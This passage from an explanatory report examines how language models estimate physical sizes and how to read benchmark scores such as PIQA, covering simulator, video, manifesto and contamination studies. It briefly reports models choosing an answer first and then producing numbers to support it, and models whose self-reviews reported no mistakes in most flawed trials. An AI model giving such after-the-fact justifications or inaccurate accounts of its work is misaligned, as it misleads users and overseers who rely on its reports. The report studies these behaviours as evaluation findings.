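The models predicted from rules they had written themselves, so a wrong size may have come from a wrong rule. In 12 of the 15 trials, the graders had already rejected the rules at some stage. The most common fault in the first version of the rules was that they did not give one rate for every kind of system. The rules passed in the other three trials, but each still had at least one wrong prediction, so faulty rules probably don't explain all the errors. Five trials per model are too few to rank the models.

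The models usually missed their own mistakes when they reviewed their work. Across the three worlds, 30 trials contained a mistake in the rules or predictions, and in 22 of them the model's review reported none.

### Experiments in a simulator

A model that can run experiments doesn't have to remember sizes, because it can measure them. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models access to MuJoCo, a program that simulates moving objects. Before answering, the models could use 26 commands to push things, let time pass and read off positions and speeds. One task is to identify the hollow sphere by watching how the spheres roll. Another is to find a block's friction by tilting a ramp until the block slides. A numerical answer has to be within about 5% of the reference value.

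Overall scores on the 105 scenes ranged from 25% to 67%, depending on the model and on whether it had 5, 10, 15 or 20 turns. More turns helped some models much more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 29.5% with 5 turns to 66.7% with 20, while GPT-5.5's stayed near 50%.

Chan and colleagues predicted that models would do better at comparing and describing than at calculating, and they report that this happened. However, they break down the scores by difficulty rather than by type of task. The easiest group, on which GPT-5.5 scored 80.6%, includes a scene that asks for a number, the speed of a falling object. The table gives scores for the four main groups, averaged over the four turn limits.

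| Concepts needed | Steps needed | Scenes | GPT-5.5 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | Average of all seven models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Up to 3 | 9 | 81 | 72 | 25 | 56 |
| One | More than 3 | 15 | 37 | 15 | 25 | 13 |
| Several | Up to 3 | 15 | 42 | 45 | 22 | 29 |
| Several | More than 3 | 15 | 67 | 58 | 72 | 48 |

Chan and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with long procedures more than with concepts. The second row fits that conclusion, but the last row doesn't, because the models did far better on its scenes, which need long procedures and several concepts, than on scenes that need long procedures and one concept.

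Even if a benchmark cleanly separates comparisons from calculations, the scores need a correction for guessing. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the scenes and guesses on the rest. If the comparisons involve two objects, it will score 70% on them, because half of its guesses will be right. It will score only about 40% on the calculations, because a guessed number is almost never within 5% of the correct answer. The 30-point gap would be due entirely to guessing.

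Some scenes also have faults that count against models. In one, the model correctly identified the rope with the higher tension, but the answer key gave the number of the weight hanging from it. In another, the designers had set the friction wrongly, so the block that should have slid less slid 40 times as far. Kimi K-2.5 noted that this contradicted physics, answered according to the simulation, and lost the point. Chan and colleagues also found 150 answers across 33 scenes that their matching program had marked wrong for reasons such as rounding or wording. PhysMent therefore suggests that models do worse at calculation than at comparison, but it can't show by how much.

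### Estimates from video

*QUANTIPHY* contains 3,355 questions about 569 videos, some simulated, some filmed in a laboratory and some from the internet. Each question gives one real measurement and asks for a size, speed or acceleration as a number. For example, a question may state that billiard balls are 57.4 mm across and ask how fast the orange one is moving. If a ball is 41 pixels wide on the screen, each pixel represents 1.4 mm, so a ball that crosses 500 pixels in a second is moving at 70 cm per second.

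To check whether models use the measurement, the researchers rescaled it, much as Tan, Feng and colleagues did with lengths. All 21 models tested scored lower afterwards. The scores below are mean relative accuracy, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Original measurement | Altered measurement | Original, with step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 29.9 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
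| Qwen3-VL 32B | 50.1 | 34.0 | 23.1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 31.6 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5 | 34.2 | 29.6 | 53.7 |

The researchers conclude that the models rely mainly on remembered knowledge of the world. They also describe GPT-5.1 giving values close to 9.8 metres per second squared for falling objects when the video implied a different value. However, the low scores after a change exaggerate the effect, because an answer that is off by 50% or more earns nothing. At a slope of 0.69, the lowest that Tan, Feng and colleagues found, an answer that should grow 20-fold grows about 8-fold. It is 60% too low and scores 0, the same as an answer that ignores the length completely. GPT-5.1's drop from 56.1 to 15.4 is therefore compatible with the model making some use of the measurement.

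Step-by-step instructions to work out the scale before the answer lowered the scores of 18 of the 21 models. One reason is that errors multiply. If a model overestimates both the real length a pixel represents and the distance in pixels by 20%, its estimate of the speed is 44% too high.

*QUANTIPHY* shows that models from 2025 were often wrong about size. It doesn't show how well they would have ordered the same objects, because it has no matching questions about which object is faster or bigger.

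### The right shape with the wrong constants

The shape of a curve is more specific than a direction but less specific than exact numbers. The blogger dynomight asked several models to predict the temperature of boiling water in a mug over time, and all of them gave curves that dropped quickly and then levelled off. Dynomight doubted that the water could cool as much in a few minutes as in the rest of the hour, so the blogger poured 8 ounces of microwaved water into a mug with a digital thermometer and took readings, every five seconds at first and every five minutes by the end. The real curve was even more lopsided than the predicted ones, so the models had the shape roughly right where dynomight's intuition was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 probably came closest, at a cost of 61 cents.

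Errors of this kind are to be expected because very hot water loses much of its heat by evaporation, which slows steeply as the water cools. An equation that treats heat loss as proportional to the temperature difference between the water and the room will therefore tend to predict cooling that is too slow at first and too fast later. Pouring also cools the water before it reaches the mug, so a curve that starts at 100 °C may start a few degrees too high. This was one run with one mug, and dynomight compared the curves by eye, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

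Programs that generate video show the same pattern more starkly. In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) filmed real objects with motion-capture cameras, gave six video models a starting image and a description of what should happen, and measured the motion in the results. Two of the models, Wan-2.2 and Genie 3, produced pendulums whose swing fitted the expected equation almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$, where 1 is a perfect fit). But the swings took 1.93 and 1.90 seconds, against 1.06 seconds for the real pendulum, as if gravity were less than a third of its real strength. If the videos were just in slow motion, a falling ball in them should accelerate at about 3 metres per second squared. Wan-2.2's ball accelerated at 0.06, and Genie 3's very slightly upwards, so no single correction would fix both motions. When the prompt didn't list implausible behaviours to avoid, Wan-2.2's pendulum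 took 6.03 seconds to swing. These results show that a model's output can closely fit the form of a physical law while getting its constants badly wrong, though the test covers only five tasks with rigid objects, and video generators are a different kind of system from language models.

### When the numbers are better than the choices

These results suggest that models learn direction but struggle with size. The strongest evidence against this comes from Lehmann and colleagues, who found that the order implied by models' numerical estimates was more accurate than the models' direct choices.

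Their questions covered ten quantities, including the heights of buildings and mountains, the lengths of rivers, the populations of cities and the heat of chilli peppers. They tested ten open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They asked about each pair, such as the Danube and the Nile, in six wordings, three asking for the larger and three for the smaller, with the pair in both orders. They also asked for each value separately and kept the model's most probable estimate. For every model, comparing its two estimates gave more accurate answers than asking it to choose directly, on average across the ten quantities. The smallest models' direct choices were barely better than guessing, even though their estimates contained useful information.

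Lehmann and colleagues found three shortcuts that pulled the choices away from the estimates:

- **Order of mention.** Models favoured whichever item came first, or whichever came second. This was the strongest of the three.
- **Fame.** Models favoured the better-known item. This often works, since famous mountains tend to be high, but the Thames is far better known than the Lena in Siberia, which is more than ten times as long.
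- **Association.** Models favoured items whose names tend to appear in the same contexts as words like "longest". This had the weakest effect.

These clues overlap, and they often point to the right answer, so a model that uses them can look knowledgeable. To separate them, the researchers built a balanced set of questions in which each clue was right half the time and independent of the others. They then calculated a risk ratio for each clue,

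$$RR = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{clue points to the right answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{clue points to the wrong answer})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the clue has no effect. The ratio for order of mention was almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B. A model with a ratio of 2 that answered 54% of the balanced questions correctly would be right 72% of the time when the larger item was in its preferred position and 36% when it wasn't. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and 1.05 to 1.15 for association.

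Larger models relied more on their own estimates, particularly when the two estimates were far apart and varied little between wordings. Relying on fame is reasonable when the estimates are uncertain, and the largest models were better at identifying when to do so. Their lead comes more from this than from better knowledge. Estimates from Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B ordered the pairs more accurately than those of much larger models, but the two models did worse when they had to choose.

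Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points and made their choices agree more often with their estimates, but some conflicts remained. In the reasoning that Lehmann and colleagues read, the models often seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it.

Given this result, a low score on "which is heavier?" may reflect a habit of choosing the first object, even when the model's estimates of the two weights would give the right answer. The result doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because the study's main score for them checks only whether they put the objects in the right order. So the study contradicts the idea that choosing is always easier for a model than estimating, but not the finding that estimates are often far off.

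### When only the order is right

Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, found a case with the opposite pattern. They asked seven models how much emphasis political parties in Japan and South Korea put on issues such as the environment or the military. The correct answers came from the Manifesto Project, whose trained coders record the percentage of each party's manifesto that is about each issue. In one version of the question, the model had to name which of four parties put the most emphasis on an issue, and in the other it had to place a single party on a scale from "not really addressed" to "core priority".

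| Task | Models (%) | Best constant answer (%) | Adjusted for the constant answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1 | 22.2 | 46 |
| Place one party at the exact level | 22.4 | 37.9 | −25 |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8 | 80.7 | −113 |

The first and last rows have nearly the same raw score but opposite meanings. The models were good at ordering the parties, but they placed individual parties less accurately than a program that always answered "not really addressed" would have. Some of the missed placements were refusals, because the instructions told the models to admit when they weren't confident. Claude Sonnet did so on more than half of the questions. Leaving out refusals raises the exact score only to about 26%.

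The wrong placements were mostly too high. Models described an issue as a moderate or core priority 72% of the time, while the coders' figures justified that description 34% of the time. Because the shift was fairly regular, it did not change the order of the parties. When Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by the models' own placements, the top party was correct 53% of the time, compared with 60% when they asked the models directly, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

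Attia and Chudziak attribute the contrast with the river lengths to what people write down. Thousands of pages give the length of the Nile, so a model can learn the number and then fail to use it in a comparison. People rarely write that a party spent 4% of its manifesto on the environment but often write that one party is greener than another, so models would learn the order without seeing the quantity.

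That account fits both studies, but the party study has another possible explanation. The coders' scale is based on percentages, while the question offered only words. An issue that takes up 4% of a manifesto counts as "minor", though someone who knew the manifesto well might call it a moderate priority. The models may have judged the emphasis well but used the words differently. Supplying the correct levels in the prompt raised placement to 95.6%, but this shows mainly that models can copy an answer. The closest parallel in physical commonsense is a rating of stiffness or brittleness, where a model also has to guess where the raters drew the lines. Estimates in kilograms or seconds don't have this problem.

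If Attia and Chudziak are right, models should be better at estimating quantities that appear on labels and in tables, such as the weight of a bag of flour, than quantities that people describe only by comparison, such as how slippery a bathroom floor is. None of these studies tested that prediction on household objects.

### Why order and size come apart

One explanation is that models handle comparison and magnitude separately internally. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) looked for this in seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked which of two numbers in different notations was larger, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580. The models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, but made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple formulas that try to read a value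 from a model's internal activity. One estimated the size of each number, and another predicted which was larger.

The comparison probe was right more than 93% of the time in every model. It also beat estimating both sizes and comparing them, by a wide margin in four of the seven models. When the two numbers were within about 15% of each other, the estimates were too noisy for that method to do better than guessing. The models' activity therefore seems to contain a comparison that doesn't come simply from subtracting one estimate from the other. Another probe could recover how many times larger one number was, so the comparison includes the ratio between the numbers as well as their order.

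This is some support for separate handling, but the task is very different from everyday physics. The numbers were printed in the question, whereas a model asked about a brick has to supply the weight itself. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. The probes learned from many examples, while the models saw only one before answering. Training on the task raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, so lack of training explains much of the gap between the probes' accuracy and the models'.

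Arithmetic is a simpler explanation for some size errors. The world in which speed follows the push requires only doubling, while Decay World requires calculating 0.99 to the power of 100. The researcher attributes the failures in Decay World to the need to apply one rule across four kinds of motion and heat, but the two worlds also differ in how hard the arithmetic is. A variant in which everything halves each minute would separate these causes by making the arithmetic easy. After two minutes, a flywheel would have a quarter of its original speed, but a model that reasoned from energy would answer half. PhysMent gives reason to doubt that arithmetic is the main problem, because its models had commands that calculated energies and forces but still chose wrong formulas and submitted intermediate results as final answers.

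Unstated facts make the size of a change harder to predict, but usually not its direction. The water in dynomight's mug cools whatever the mug is made of, but the temperature it reaches depends on the details. The estimate that the water and mug would settle at about 73 °C is based on the mug absorbing 850 joules per kilogram for each degree. It would be just as reasonable to use 1,000 joules, or to keep 850 and suppose that the water had already cooled to 95 °C during pouring, and either change lowers the estimate to about 70 °C. Missing facts can't explain the results on Decay World, where the observations supply everything the calculation needs.

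The format of the answer can also create or hide a gap. Attia and Chudziak checked whether the models' choices of top party agreed with their placements. They agreed in 86% of cases when each model ended its answer with a labelled line, but in only 58% when a program had to find the verdict in ordinary prose. In a quarter of the prose answers, the program extracted the same party as both highest and lowest. The models' placements were about equally accurate either way, so most of the apparent contradiction came from the program. Any claim that a model's comparisons conflict with its numbers should include a check of how the researchers extracted the answers.

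These causes call for different remedies. A calculator helps with arithmetic, adding the missing facts helps with incomplete questions, and a labelled answer line helps prevent misread answers. If a model uses a shortcut such as favouring the first item, testers can ask the question in both orders or have the model estimate both values before it chooses.

### How current the results are

The invented worlds and PhysMent experiments used the newest language models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the developers of those models have since released stronger ones. dynomight's best result came from the older Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in *QUANTIPHY* dates from November 2025, and the party study, though recent, used models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The studies by Lehmann and colleagues and by Yuchi and colleagues used open models that are small by current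 standards.

These figures therefore don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The trend in Lehmann and colleagues' results suggests that models' choices conflict less with their estimates as the models get larger, and GPT-4.1, a larger model, already answered 94% of Yuchi and colleagues' mixed-notation questions correctly. It is harder to predict whether the errors in Decay World will persist, because the models that made them were among the best available a few months earlier. That test is easy to repeat, since its prompts and grading rules are public and a full run on three models takes 45 trials.

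## Reading a published score

When a company releases a new model, the only evidence it publishes about physical commonsense is often a PIQA score, listed in a table of twenty or thirty benchmarks. In 2026, a strong model's published score may be 84.4 or 96.0.

### Where PIQA stands in 2026

In April 2026, Tencent published the model card for its Hy3 preview, a page of facts released with the model. The card compares four large base models, which were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each PIQA prompt began with four solved examples.

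| Base model | Parameters (billions) | PIQA (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 1,043 | 84.9 | 71.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 | 84.7 | 61.0 |
| Hy3 preview | 295 | 84.4 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 84.2 | 59.4 |

The four models differ by 17 points on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but by only 0.7 points on PIQA. If Tencent used the usual 1,838 development items, each PIQA score has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way from chance alone, so the PIQA scores on the card are too close to rank the models. A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate models that differ clearly on other tests.

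Small models do not score far below large ones. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on two small models built by one researcher, also gives log-likelihood scores for many open base models. Among them, Qwen3.5 scored 71.9% with 0.8 billion parameters and 80.6% with 9 billion. Google reports 78.9% and 81.0% for two base versions of Gemma 3n, a model for phones and laptops. Going from 9 billion parameters to a trillion therefore adds only about four points.

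According to LLM Reference (2026), a website that collects published scores, Baidu's card for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reports a PIQA score of 96.0 for that model and between 93.6 and 95.2 for the other models in the row. The human score, from a majority vote, is 94.9%. LLM Reference also lists a newer Tencent base model, Hy4 flash, at 84.4%.

A gap of almost 12 points between two current base models is too large to come from a difference in knowledge of household objects. The scoring procedure is a more likely cause. Baidu's row is labeled "EM", a common abbreviation for exact match, in which a program compares the model's written answer with the gold label. Tencent's figures are in the range that log-likelihood scoring usually gives.

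*Think Twice* shows how much the score of one model family can vary. It tested open models both as base models and after post-training, which is further training to follow instructions.

| Model | Base (%) | Post-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity Nano | 81.9 | 81.8 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 81.7 | 85.7 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 80.7 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.6 | 91.4 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 79.9 | 53.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 79.1 | 73.9 |

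The base scores fall within a 3-point range, while the post-trained scores span 38 points. Trinity Nano is first in one column and fourth in the other. OLMoE can't have lost nearly all its knowledge of objects during post-training, so its 53.1% probably reflects trouble with the form of the question. The post-trained percentages are also consistent with a sample of about 418 items, which would give a score near 90% a margin of error of about 3 points.

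A written answer can help partly because the prompt shows the model both options together. Inspect Evals (2026), a UK government collection of test code, collects PIQA answers this way. In its sample item, about getting a cage ready for guinea pigs, the two solutions differ only in the bedding, which is ripped paper strips in one and ripped jeans material in the other. A model given both can compare paper with denim directly. When full options are scored by log-likelihood, the shared words about the water bottle and the food dish add noise to both totals.

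A ranking that mixes the two procedures means little. LLM Reference, for example, ranks Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, a post-trained model from 2024, second at 88.6%, ahead of much larger base models from 2026. Some developers also leave out PIQA. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives a WinoGrande score but no PIQA score for the base model, and its table for the finished model includes neither.

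### What the last few points contain

A model that scores 96% on 1,838 items misses about 74. Some of those items are hard, some have wrong labels, and some have two defensible answers. The guinea pig item may have two defensible answers. Many owners line cages with fleece, so torn denim is not obviously wrong, although loose threads could catch on an animal's feet.

An item that every model gets right can't help to rank them, so few items in a saturated benchmark separate the leading models. When those models all score around 95% on the benchmark's 1,838 items, their ranking depends on the hundred or so that at least one of them gets wrong. These are more likely than the rest to be mislabelled or ambiguous, which makes the ranking less reliable than the benchmark's size suggests.

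If 4% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect model would score 96%, so the score alone doesn't show whether Baidu's model has reached such a ceiling or still answers 4% of the items incorrectly. Comparing several models' answers to each item would help, because an item that several unrelated models miss is more likely to have a wrong label than one that only one model misses.

### Contamination

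A benchmark is contaminated when its items, or the sources from which people wrote them, are in a model's training text. Suppose a model would get a share $a$ of fresh items right and has memorised the gold labels for a random share $c$ of the test. Its score is

$$s = c + (1-c)\,a$$

A model that has memorised 30% of the labels ($c = 0.30$) and gets 90% of the other questions right ($a = 0.90$) scores 93%, three points too high. Memorised labels include the wrong ones, so a contaminated model can also score above the ceiling set by label errors. If 4% of the labels are wrong, that ceiling is 96%, but a model that knows every right answer and has memorised 30% of the labels would score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.96, or 97.2%.

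A model may have seen PIQA's items in training, because they have been on the public web since 2019. PIQA's annotators also took their ideas from instructables.com, so a model that never saw the item about making a backpack out of duct tape may still have read a page on how to do it. This second kind of exposure is harder to object to, since reading how-to pages is a fair way to learn about materials. It becomes a problem when a model picks a solution because the phrasing is familiar.

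Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) looked for such overlap in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, by searching the training text for long runs of words that also occur in the test items. They flagged 29% of PIQA, and GPT-3 scored about 3 points lower on the unflagged items. This drop may not be due to memorisation, because a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar one. They suspected that items copied from web pages were easier, but couldn't prove it.

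The overlap check on GPT-3 is a poor guide to contamination in current models. OpenAI had collected GPT-3's training text before PIQA came out, so the overlap could only have come from the web pages PIQA's writers drew on. A 2026 model's training text could include the development items and their labels.

New questions are the best safeguard against memorisation. Several commercial models also did well on the new questions in *Global PIQA*, so memorising the original PIQA can't fully explain the high scores on it. Memorisation could still explain a point or two, which is as large as the current gap between the leading models.

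### Does a higher score predict anything else?

Criterion validity is how well a benchmark score predicts performance on other tasks that need the same ability. Someone choosing a model for a cooking assistant, for example, cares about PIQA only if its ranking of models carries over to other tasks. A benchmark can have low criterion validity even if its labels are clean and it has no artifacts.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026) directly tests criterion validity. The researchers scored 23 open models on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA, and on a repaired version of each. The models have 1 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. Two of the repairs filter out doubtful items, which leaves about 1,500 of HellaSwag's 10,000. The other two, including PIQA's, reword the questions.

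They then ran the models on eight downstream tasks whose results the benchmarks ought to predict. TRIP, whose stories contain contradictory physical events, was the most physical. The others were about the order and timing of events in dialogues, characters' false beliefs, emotions, sarcasm, indirect requests, presuppositions, and what speakers imply.

Three of the four repaired tests ranked the models much as the originals did, which is what one would expect if faulty items lowered every model's score by about the same amount. The reworded WinoGrande ranked the models differently and was less predictive. Its rank correlation with the false-belief task was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original.

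Before any adjustment, benchmark scores correlated reliably with performance on TRIP and false beliefs and, less consistently, on sarcasm. The results are discouraging for a buyer choosing a model. PIQA had the highest average correlation with the eight tasks, at only 0.38. A model's rank on PIQA differed from its rank on a downstream task by 5.7 positions on average, compared with about 7.7 for two random orderings of 23 models. The top three models on PIQA and the top three on a task typically shared about one model.

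Even a strong correlation may only mean that some models are better at everything. The researchers therefore adjusted for each model's size, its family, and its scores on three tests that don't require common sense, covering grammar, mathematics and logic, and graduate-level science. No correlation remained statistically significant after these adjustments.

The benchmarks may still measure something specific. With 23 models and that many adjustments, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.5 to count as significant, and more than that after correcting for testing many pairs, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. Some of the adjusted correlations were large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP.

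The researchers also fitted a formula to five families and used it to predict the scores of the sixth, repeating this for each family. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. For TRIP, size and the three control tests alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.04, and adding the commonsense scores raised it to 0.45. For false beliefs, it rose from −0.28 to 0.48. It reached 0.24 for presuppositions, while predictions for emotions and sarcasm were worse than guessing the average.

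The adjusted correlations test whether the benchmarks add any information once the model's family is known, whereas the predictions are for a family that was not used to fit the formula. A commonsense score could improve predictions for an unfamiliar family just by being a good measure of overall quality. The control tests are a poor measure of quality for some of these models, because small models from 2022 can do little more than guess at graduate-level science.

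The gain on TRIP also can't be credited to PIQA, because the formula used an average of all four benchmarks. Some of the gain may come from format, since TRIP and the benchmarks all involve choosing between written alternatives, and the researchers scored everything by log-likelihood. If the benchmarks measured separate abilities, a physical benchmark should predict physical tasks best. Over the whole set, benchmarks predicted tasks from other areas better than tasks from their own, though the physical area came closest to the expected pattern.

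The experiment includes no model newer than 2024 and no leading commercial system, and none of its models wrote out an answer. The downstream sets are small, with about 100 items for TRIP, 60 for the dialogues and 31 for emotions. On 100 items, a score of 70% has a margin of error of 9 points either way, and that much noise would weaken any correlation. The correlation is probably weaker still for the strongest models of late 2026, because their scores all lie between 93% and 96%, a range too narrow to predict much.

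### Naming a material and judging its density

A downstream task can also include questions about physical quantities. For *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) placed scans of everyday objects in scans of real places, made the objects fall and collide in a physics simulator, and turned the results into 141,000 four-option questions. They tested 54 open vision-language models, plus GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1.

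The models named an object's material correctly 42.6% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. Their scores across properties such as density and mass ranged from 23.6% to 34.0%. Recognising cotton or wood resembles the picture labelling that such models train on heavily. Judging mass also requires estimating the object's volume.

When the researchers masked the object, 12 of the 31 models that can take video scored higher than with the object in view. Those models were evidently answering from typical values. Telling the models an object's approximate mass improved their answers to other questions about as much as giving the exact mass. This is consistent with the models not knowing rough magnitudes, though the researchers caution that the hint may just have made guessing easier.

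Cavada and colleagues compared 41 models' scores on NewtPhys with their average scores on eight popular image-and-text benchmarks. The correlation was 0.67 overall, and 0.72 for questions about space and about viewpoint. It fell to 0.39 for materials and 0.36 for mechanics, which covers collisions and other interactions. They conclude that what the field calls commonsense is not an adequate stand-in for physical understanding.

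That conclusion is reasonable for the benchmarks they tested, but those did not include PIQA, and some, such as one for reading text in images, were never presented as tests of physics. The correlations are also low partly because scores are low. The best open models beat the worst by only 13 points on materials and 16 on mechanics, compared with 20 to 50 elsewhere, so there is less variation between models for any other test to predict.

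The answers on density also deserve some doubt, because the simulator's values come from ranges that a vision-language model suggested. The gold label for a mug is therefore a plausible density, not a measured one. The study has no human baseline, and people might also do badly at judging density from a video. It is good evidence that naming materials and estimating their properties are separate skills in these models, but weaker evidence of how far the models fall short of an ordinary adult.

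### A reading of one report

Suppose a company announces that its new model scores 96% on PIQA, up from 95% for the previous one. The test had about 1,800 items, and the report gives a margin of error of about one point on each score. The report doesn't mention wrong labels, give an answer-only baseline or include any questions that require a numerical answer.

The new model missed 72 items and the previous one missed 90. A press release could truthfully describe this 18-item difference as a 20% cut in errors. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.4 percentage points, so the true change could range from a slight loss to a gain of more than two points.

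Both models answered the same items, though, and that allows a sharper test. Items that both got right or both got wrong say nothing about which is better. Only the rest count, and how many there are depends on how far the errors overlap:

| Missed by both | Missed only by the old model | Missed only by the new model | Chance of so large a gap between equally good models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 68 | About 15% |
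| 60 | 30 | 12 | Under 1% |

The published scores fit both rows. The second row is more realistic, because both models will miss many of the same mislabelled items. If they share about 40 or more misses, the difference between their scores is unlikely to be due to chance. The company has these counts and could publish them in one line.

If a company's new model really does score 96% where its old one scored 95%, it matches more of the gold labels. The gain may come from better knowledge of objects, from more of the test items appearing in the training data, or from a changed prompt, which can shift a score by far more than one point. Wrong labels also make it harder to tell how close either model is to perfect accuracy. By the formula for label errors, scores of 95% and 96% would mean true accuracies of about 96% and 97% if 1% of the labels are wrong, and about 99% and 100% if 4% are.

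Readers can reasonably conclude that both models usually pick the better of two short written solutions to household problems in English, about as often as PIQA's human voters do. The old model was already nearly as good as the new one, so the score alone is no reason to switch.

The report doesn't support the claim that the new model has more physical commonsense, or that it understands objects better than people do. Without an answer-only baseline, we can't tell how much of the 96% depends on reading the goal, and Gemma 3 12B scored 77% from the options alone. The score also doesn't show whether the model would suggest a good solution unprompted, notice that a question leaves out a necessary fact, or estimate the weight of a full bucket to within a factor of two. A company that wants a model for a kitchen robot would learn more from testing models on fifty questions about its own pans,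 with measured answers, than from the difference between 95% and 96%.

### What to look for

- The number of items, and whether the developer used the whole set or a sample.
- How the models answered (by log-likelihood, with a letter, or after reasoning), how many solved examples the prompt contained, and whether all of this was the same for every model in the table.
- Who ran the competing models, since a score copied from another company's card may come from a different procedure.
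- A margin on the difference between two models, or the number of items that only one of them got right.
- An estimate of the share of wrong labels, particularly for scores above 90%.
- Results on items written after the model's training text was collected.
- The score with the question removed.
- Numerical questions with stated tolerances, if the developer makes any claim about quantities.
- Results on a task like the one the reader has in mind.
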